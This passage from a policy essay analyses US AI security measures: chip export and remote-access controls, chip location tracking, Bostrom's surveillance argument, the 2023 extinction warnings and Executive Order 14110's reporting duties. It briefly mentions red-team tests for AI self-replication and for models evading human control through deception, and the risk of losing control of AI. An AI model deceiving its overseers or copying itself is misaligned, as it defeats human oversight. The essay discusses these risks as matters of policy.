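Controls on China alone left an obvious route through other countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued what people call the AI diffusion rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes its three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy almost freely, countries such as China could buy almost nothing, and most of the world fell in between, with national limits equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips over three years. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.)

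BIS presented the rule as a way to protect against malicious actors while still giving cooperative countries access to American AI, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and companies were unsure which parts still counted as guidance.

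This was a partial desecuritisation. Officials dropped the worldwide system because they judged the loss of sales and goodwill too great, not because they had decided that the threat had gone, and they kept the older controls on China.

### Licences for a share of the sale

The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that China could buy the much stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The conditions included limiting shipments of a product to China to half of the amount sold to American customers and requiring the buyer to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

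The chips also had to pass through a laboratory in the United States, where they would presumably incur a 25 per cent import tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. Routing the chips through the United States helps with a legal difficulty, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids BIS to charge for licences. Congressional Research Service analysts raised both points after the H20 deal, and reported that former officials worried about trading security decisions for revenue.

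A government that sells exceptions to its chip ban seems not to believe that its survival is at stake. Supporters of the policy argued, however, that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy chips a generation behind the best. If they are right, the sales also serve security. But then the ban and its relaxation rest on the same claim about China, and an outsider has little chance of telling a security judgement from a commercial one. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under licence.

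### Who is renting the chips?

Chinese companies can also rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any. A BIS rule on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that its supporters had to persuade those two bodies rather than BIS.

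An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. Sites that work together as one pool count as a single data centre, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers across several buildings. The same limit applies to companies from 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, and from Macau.

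The exporter must collect information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The American government thus gets companies to investigate one another's customers. A data centre that already serves customers under Chinese ownership or control has 90 days to obtain a licence.

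BIS exempted computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a website shows. It classes these systems as "SI tools" in its definition. SI stands for super intelligence, which the administration now prefers to the term artificial intelligence. The new term makes systems that recommend products or videos sound more dangerous than they are.

BIS also reinterpreted an older control, which covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Officials now say this phrase has always covered chips in a foreign data centre when a Chinese company was the main remote user, and they advised companies that had read it differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. As with the NSA's telephone records, officials extended a power by reinterpreting existing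 law, but this time they published their interpretation, so companies can challenge it.

The November rule also requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. It formally ends the diffusion rule and removes the export-control category for model weights, even though the government had used export law against two Anthropic models in June.

### Customer checks for cloud firms

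An older plan, which did depend on a declared emergency, would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. President Obama declared that emergency in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, and his successors renewed it every year. Trump used it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to order the Commerce Department to write the identification rules, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise their attacks.

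The department published its proposal in January 2024. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify who the customer was;
- identify the people who ultimately owned the account;
- keep the records for two years after the account closed;
- tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

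President Biden had added the last duty through an order in October 2023. Most of this is step 2 on the scale, but the department could also have restricted or forbidden accounts from a particular country or person.

The plan was aimed at foreign customers, but a company would have to ask all its customers to find out which were foreign. Cloud firms also objected that customers would move to foreign competitors with no such rule, much as encryption companies had argued in the 1990s. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction on AI training, but his own 2021 order remained in force.

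The November 2026 rule kept the idea, applying it to customers through chip exports without requiring an emergency. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Act would let the Commerce Department license remote use itself where it found a serious risk.

### Chips that report where they are

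Smugglers can get around export licences by reselling the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that traders in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was no evidence of diversion. In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that chips remain where the licence allows.

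A 2025 draft in House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered several ways to comply. Inspectors could visit, or an American-owned operator could certify that it still had every chip. The third method was an electronic check, which works roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that no other device can answer for it.
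3. The server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

A chip can delay its reply to a server to seem further away than it is, but it can't seem nearer. A prompt reply to a server in Singapore would therefore show that the chip was not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated a method based on response times on H100 chips.

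In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. But on 30 November it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use Nvidia software that can report the chips' location for American audits. This makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to sustain.

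A better objection is that attackers could exploit the added function, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Supporters reply that the bill does not require a switch to disable chips remotely (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). That answers the fear of sabotage by Washington, but not the fear of faulty software, which would call for outside testing. A later version of the bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security* (2026), began by ordering an assessment of the possible methods.

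Location checks and customer checks provide different information, so neither can replace the other. For example, a chip in Malaysia passes a location check even if a Chinese company is renting it.

| Measure | What it reveals | About whom | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal of 2024 | Identity, payment and contact details; some AI training | Foreign customers of American cloud firms | Not final when Biden left office |
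| Remote-access rule of 2026 | Ownership of customers and how much computing they use | Customers of data centres abroad | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Approximate location of chips | Owners and operators of data centres | Awaiting a vote |

Of these measures, only the 2024 duty to report certain training would show officials what a customer was computing. The measures would provide little evidence of whether a model was dangerous.

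By 4 December negotiators had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Two companion bills were to go in with it. The Match Act would put pressure on allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for later administrations to loosen them (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Congress mostly feared that the executive would be too lenient, whereas legislatures usually seek a check on emergency powers to prevent overreach.

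A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a related measure from the defence bill. In November 2026 media reports linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy, and both parties called for tighter controls. This seems to fit Balzacq's theory of securitisation. But the scandal cannot fully explain the support for tighter controls, because a House committee had already approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to two in January, and all three bills were due to enter the Senate's version of the defence bill by July.

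### Bostrom's argument for preventive surveillance

Chip tracking watches machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a state might one day have to watch everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he was concerned with civilisation, not with any one country, and with dangerous inventions in general, not only AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. Most inventions have been useful or mixed. A black ball would be one that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.
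2. Humanity has been lucky so far. Atomic bombs need scarce material and large plants. If physics had allowed anyone to build one from household materials, cities could hardly have survived.
3. The world is in what Bostrom calls a semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot reliably stop people from secretly preparing a crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation if they could.
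4. If invention continues under these conditions, a black ball will probably turn up at some point, and somebody will use it. This is the hypothesis itself.
5. Nobody can stop all dangerous research everywhere or remove every destructive motive. The remaining protection is extremely effective preventive policing and, where states are the danger, effective global governance.

As an example of such policing, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time, blur intimate images, and alert a human officer if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. This is step 5 on the scale because it would suspend ordinary rights for everyone with no end date.

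Bostrom gave the hypothesis no probability, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He did not conclude that governments should build the system now. He warned that a despot could use it to crush opposition, that it could enforce a bad ideology permanently, and that global government might itself be catastrophic. The hypothesis gives a reason for such measures, but other reasons can outweigh it.

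The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the danger of permanent totalitarianism should be taken seriously. Totalitarian states have tended to soften when a new leader took over or when their citizens could see that people lived better elsewhere. Good surveillance would help a regime screen out reformers, and under a world government there would be no other country for citizens to compare with their own. Someone defending Bostrom can rightly reply that extinction is also permanent, but the choice then depends on which disaster is more likely, and there is little evidence about either.

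False alarms are a more practical problem. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder. A system that detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. Requiring a second, independent check of the same quality would cut the number of innocent people flagged to about 8,000, but would raise the number of plotters missed from 80 to about 160. If new technology lets one person destroy a city, missing 160 is far too many. The argument for surveillance therefore depends on near-perfect detection, but to miss fewer plotters, a government has to investigate more innocent people.

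Defences may also improve. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the programmer Vitalik Buterin argued for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but doubts that this will always be possible. They disagree largely about how often attack beats defence, which probably differs between viruses and cyberattacks.

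The fifth premise is the weakest, because governments have many options between ordinary policing and making everyone wear a surveillance collar. They can restrict the few materials or machines that a particular weapon needs, as they do with uranium and anthrax, and Bostrom himself discusses tighter control of DNA synthesis. Chip tracking is a measure of this kind, but it is useful only while dangerous AI needs chips that few people own.

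### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI as capable as a human expert was plausible by 2027, and that such systems might then automate AI research and soon produce something far more capable. He thought that whoever had this more capable AI first could gain a decisive military advantage, and that AI companies protected their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He therefore expected and wanted the government to bring the leading laboratories into a single national project by 2027 or 2028.

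The strongest part of his case concerns safety. A company in a close commercial race has little time to test a dangerous system, whereas a country with a secure lead could afford to slow down at the critical point. He also thought that elected leaders, courts and a military chain of command would control such a weapon better than a start-up's board. These are serious points even for someone who doubts his dates. (He had an interest too, having founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.)

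In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the first recommendation of its annual report. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The commission offered little evidence that Beijing had a comparable crash programme.

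Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier commission, opposed the idea. With Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, he argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond if its rival tried to build a decisive weapon. It could steal the models, sabotage the data centres or, in the worst case, attack them. The criticism is powerful because it accepts Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes. If superintelligence would decide the balance of power, a public race to build it gives the other side a strong reason to stop it by force.

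In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for using AI in science, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The programme did not nationalise any laboratory, and private companies still build the leading models.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Fear of China can also weaken the state's control over companies at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In February 2025, Vice President Vance said in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The next month, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

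Abiri rejects three assumptions behind the argument. The first is that a lead lasts, although the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation. The third is that a country is more secure without safety rules. He argues that unregulated models would give terrorists and hostile states better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

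His first point is the most persuasive, but it also raises doubts about how much the chip controls achieve, since the gap shrank while they were in force. Defenders can answer that it would have shrunk faster without them, though nobody can check this. The second point is weaker because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and car makers' adaptation to emission limits is weak evidence about AI. Abiri also stresses, correctly, that the argument suits companies that want less oversight, but the race could still be real.

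The counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fit this pattern, since American texts that used the language of threat seldom called for regulation. Naming a foreign enemy helps justify restrictions on that enemy and support for the domestic companies that compete with it. The chip rules reduced those companies' sales but did not restrict what they could train in the United States.

The race argument does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one.

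## The 2023 extinction warning and the Biden executive order

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads warned that their own technology might wipe out humanity. Unlike the officials who designed the chip controls, they named no foreign enemy. Five months after the best known of these warnings, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

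### What the surveys asked

The nearest thing to a collective assessment came from AI Impacts, a small research group in California. In 2022 it wrote to about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. It asked them how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5 per cent. A quarter said zero, and almost half said 10 per cent or more.

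AI Impacts also asked part of the sample how likely it was that people would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 162 answers was 10 per cent. In March 2023 two campaigners from the Center for Humane Technology opened a widely watched talk by claiming that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct because they failed to control AI. They left out disempowerment and did not say that the figure came from 162 people.

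In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered a larger survey, about 15 per cent of those invited. Their median estimates were again 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. AI Impacts published the results in January 2024, too late to influence Biden's order.

With response rates this low, the medians depend heavily on who chose to reply. If everyone who ignored the 2022 survey would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. Wording also strongly affected the answers. In 2023 the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. People who build AI also have no proven skill at forecasting its effects on the world. The surveys are decent evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but they are a poor guide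 to its size. Nobody could test for extinction risk the way the biologists of the 1970s could test altered bacteria, by feeding them to mice and counting the infections.

### Two letters and a request for licences

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter about AI development. Its signatories asked every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 had offered to stop some of their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter had no large model to stop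 training. The companies that did have one were competing with one another.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest award, with Yann LeCun. LeCun dismissed the danger and did not sign.

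Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the May statement as macrosecuritisation in the language of threat, because it names humanity as the referent object and puts AI beside nuclear war. They place the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, under the logic of risk. Those scientists also spoke of catastrophe, but they proposed research and international governance. The May statement proposed no measures, so people who wanted a worldwide ban and people who wanted research grants could both sign it.

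Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been more specific two weeks earlier. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. In July Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the subcommittee that AI might let many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. In September the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan for licensing.

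Altman had asked for a measure at step 3 on the scale. Congress heard the request but never passed it. Meanwhile, in July, the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, a step 1 measure. The companies mainly promised to test models before release and protect them from theft.

### Researchers, funders and fellowships

The warning also reached the government through people who moved between institutions. Much of these institutions' money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on the board. It later supported the Center for AI Safety and paid for most of a new research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

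Jason Matheny, the member of the National Security Commission on AI who joined the White House staff in 2021, had founded the Georgetown centre. In 2022 he became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. That December Politico reported that RAND's researchers had helped shape the reporting rules in Biden's order. Politico had also reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

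The government also had links to the AI laboratories. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI and then founded a group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the government's new AI institute.

A senator might hear the same concern from a think tank, a fellow in the office and a non-profit group, and mistake it for three independent judgements when one funder had supported all of them. The shared funding does not make the assessment wrong. RAND exists to advise the government, and Szilard also needed a well-connected economist to get a letter to Roosevelt.

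### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he relied on his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and he declared no emergency. Most of the order told federal agencies what to do about matters such as privacy, discrimination, immigration and jobs. The part that bound companies was section 4.2, which used the power to demand information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department, on a continuing basis:

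- what they were training or planned to train, and how they were protecting the work from theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights, and how they were guarding them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a system to do harm. These covered help with biological weapons, attacks on software, and the ability of a model to copy itself.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

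The duty applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many. An H100 chip can do 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity, so 25,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 117 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A cluster counted as very large if it could do 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at full speed, it could reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

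Officials based the threshold on computing power because a company knows that figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But computing power is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch. The order let the Commerce Department change the threshold.

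This was a reporting duty, step 2 on the scale. A company that had filed its reports could train and release its model whatever the tests showed.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such a duty fits ordinary politics, since aircraft and drug makers report test results without anyone claiming that survival is at stake. In their view, the government would probably have needed securitisation first if it had wanted to register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. The order's vocabulary supports this view, as regulation accounted for 20 per cent of the passages they coded in it and militarisation for under 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, regulation accounted for about 3 per cent and militarisation for about 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

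The order's legal basis, however, was less ordinary. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that Biden had been moved by broad social harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, but had drawn the authority for section 4.2 from a Cold War law on national defence. The contrast is a little unfair, because section 4.2 itself dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models. But even without an emergency, Biden departed from normal procedure by using a defence statute to do what Congress had not agreed to do through ordinary legislation.

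### How far the duty went, and how it ended

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel leading developers to report information, particularly about safety tests. The Commerce Department collected this information by surveying a few companies. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have required companies to report every quarter. Those with nothing to report would have had to confirm it, according to the rule's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's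 *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*.

The department never finished the rule. It announced no penalties and published none of the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the information changed any decision. Few if any models seem to have crossed the threshold while the order was in force.

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, calling it dangerous to innovation. Trump revoked it by Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Because Biden had created the duty by executive order, Trump could end it the same way. No court had ruled against it, and no time limit had run out.

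The US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the order, lasted longer. Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, to write guidelines for testing AI, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the institute within that agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, which may be why they attracted less opposition than the reporting duty.

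In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which is close to an accusation of false securitisation. Yet he also gave the centre a more conventional security mission, telling it to concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

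### Did the experts persuade the state?

Parts of the order are hard to explain without the experts. Section 4.2 covered models that might evade human control through deception, and it asked about self-replication. No defence agency had a long-standing interest in either, while AI safety researchers had written about both for years. The reports about RAND suggest a plausible route for these ideas. (Other influences were less scholarly. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain.)

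But the experts got much less than they had asked for. The order did not mention extinction, pause AI development or require licences. Biden seems not to have fully accepted that AI might end the human race, since he responded with a quarterly questionnaire. He does seem to have accepted that the most capable models could threaten national security and that the government knew too little about them.

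### The charge that companies exploited the warning

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. The tobacco industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives drew attention to speculative future harms, which made present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and made the companies seem like the only ones able to control their creations. He points out that Musk and the other executives who called for a moratorium did not observe it.

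There is some evidence for this. While Altman was asking senators for licences, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Licensing might have suited large companies, which can afford lawyers and testers more easily than small rivals. Biden's order set its threshold so high that nobody had to change a product already on sale. The companies' arguments also changed with their audience. By 2025 OpenAI was warning the White House about China, and Amazon was telling it that "open markets" best served national security, as Abiri records.

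Still, the charge explains only part of what happened. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and many of the academics who signed had no company to protect. Researchers had worried about losing control of intelligent machines for decades before these companies existed. Executives who sincerely feared the race might also refuse to pause alone, because their rivals would carry on, so failing to pause doesn't show that they were lying. Present harms also remained part of policy, and much of Biden's order was about them. Kayser-Bril says that an American government paper of 2016 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The Obama administration's main report that year did discuss fears of superintelligence, but concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret agreement between the executives is unlikely. He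 thinks they more probably noticed a useful story and kept telling it, which is quite believable.

Other critics have judged the extinction argument by three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether it is right by the standards of the people it affects. They think it fails all three. They argue that intelligence depends on living in a body among other people, so a machine cannot have it. They also find that many people making the argument stand to profit, and that it relies on a Western habit of giving distant future benefits more weight than present injustice.

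Their point about profit is a good reason for scrutiny, although they accept that some of the speakers are sincere. The argument about intelligence is weaker, because the danger depends on what a system can do. It could find a flaw in a bank's software or help somebody make a pathogen without understanding anything in the philosophers' sense.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety groups have taken over from elected institutions the task of deciding how much risk to accept, and that they use talk of extinction and a race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into the armed forces. Engineers in other dangerous industries start from an agreed limit on risk. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the study of nuclear risk, proposed that nuclear power should never expose the public to more than about 100 deaths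 a year per million people, roughly the risk in routine life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and elected institutions should decide how much of it to accept.

The criticism applies rather well to Biden's order, which required test results without saying what result would be unacceptable. One reply is that Starr's method needs a record of failures, or at least parts whose failure rates engineers can measure, and nobody has such data for a catastrophe caused by AI. Another is that people who fear extinction are often the most opposed to using AI in weapons, though Khlaaf and Myers West tend to group them with people who favour it.

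### Existing security aims

A third explanation is that officials fitted the warning to work they already did. This would match Bigo's account of agencies describing new dangers in terms that suit their existing tools. The bureau that runs export controls drafted the reporting rule and put it among its regulations on industrial surveys, which the government has long used to find out what defence suppliers can make. Section 4.8 of the order called for a second document on national security, which the White House issued a year later as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum's recipients included the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The aims in its title included making AI safe and harnessing it "to Fulfill National Security Objectives".

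Events after January 2025 support this explanation. The reporting duty ended, but testing for cyber and weapons risks continued under an administration that had no sympathy for the 2023 letters. Habit cannot explain, however, why officials began asking about deception and self-replication. Most likely, experts supplied the list of dangers, while officials supplied the legal power and the referent object it could serve, the nation. Companies influenced how light the reporting burden was, though they had little need to oppose a questionnaire.

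### Why appeals to humanity's survival fail

The shift in concern from humanity to the nation follows a pattern that Nathan Sears had studied. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that security policy should centre on the survival of humankind, since people had created several dangers that could destroy civilisation. In his later doctoral thesis, he asked why great powers had rarely acted that way.

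In his explanation, the audience that must accept a claim about human survival is the strongest states, because no world government can act for humanity. These states are usually rivals, and their leaders also hear a second claim, that national survival depends on staying ahead. When rivalry is intense, leaders tend to accept the national claim, because a state that holds back could lose everything if its rival does not. The failure of the Baruch plan in 1946 is the classic example.

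According to Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, the great powers agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for extraordinary action, but did not agree on international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss or AI. Belfield doubts that biological weapons count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears missed a success, the limits on anti-missile defences that the superpowers accepted. If he is right about both, rivals can reach agreement, but signing a treaty is weak evidence that a state will comply with it.

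Sears's account also risks being circular. He counts an appeal to humanity as a failure when states do too little to protect humankind, and explains the failure by saying that states put national security first. Unless historians can show, independently of the outcome, what leaders believed at the time, this explanation comes close to restating the failure.

Other papers propose different causes. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, by Uchaev and Kvartalnov, compares the atomic negotiations of the 1940s with the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. It finds that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, coming to see them as a lasting condition, which removes the urgency that exceptional measures need. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, by Lewis Jones (2025), argues that states have grown attached to nuclear deterrence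 because its routines give them a stable sense of who they are. These explanations are compatible with Sears's and may better explain why states fail to agree when tension is low.

The AI case fits Sears's argument uncomfortably well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, organised the statement of May 2023 and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) less than two years later. That paper recommends looking at AI through "a national security lens", with sabotage to deter rivals and chip factories at home. Hendrycks may have judged that officials would listen to nothing else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links the extinction warning to national security by arguing that states which fear being overtaken could race until humanity loses control of the technology.

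Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful. They argue that when a government makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it also keeps those models from terrorists, which benefits everyone. They point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons for reasons of national security, and that the treaty banning such weapons came afterwards. By this argument, a national measure helps humanity when the danger is shared but harms it when the aim is to beat a rival.

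### Whether "humanity" extends the power of states

Sears regretted that appeals to humanity fail, but Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that if one succeeded, a few powerful states would present their own interests as those of the species. Somebody has to decide who counts as humanity, what threatens it and which measures will save it, and in practice the strongest governments and their advisers would do so. States have often used violence in the name of civilisation against people they placed outside it.

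They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat such as an approaching army eventually passes, but there is always another condition that might one day lead to harm. If every condition that could make a catastrophe possible justifies emergency measures, those measures never have to end. Their example is Bostrom's imagined surveillance of the whole world.

The second objection is stronger because it applies to any government, even one that sincerely means to protect everybody. The first is a reason to distrust politicians who invoke "humanity", but asteroids or pandemics would endanger people in every country however badly politicians had used the word. Belfield quotes Sears admitting that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference in the aim of 'creating humanity'".

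The letters of 2023 did not lead to anything on the scale that Hobson and Corry feared. After the warning about human extinction, the United States obtained a modest power over its own companies, in the form of an industrial survey, and soon gave it up. Hobson and Corry were right, however, to expect that governments would respond to a planetary danger with the instruments of national security.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

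An earlier campaign on AI suggests that a frightening message can win supporters without achieving its aim. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and sought a ban on weapons that choose and attack people without human control. It won the support of almost two hundred organisations and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners. Ten years later there was no treaty, although campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each succeeded in less time.

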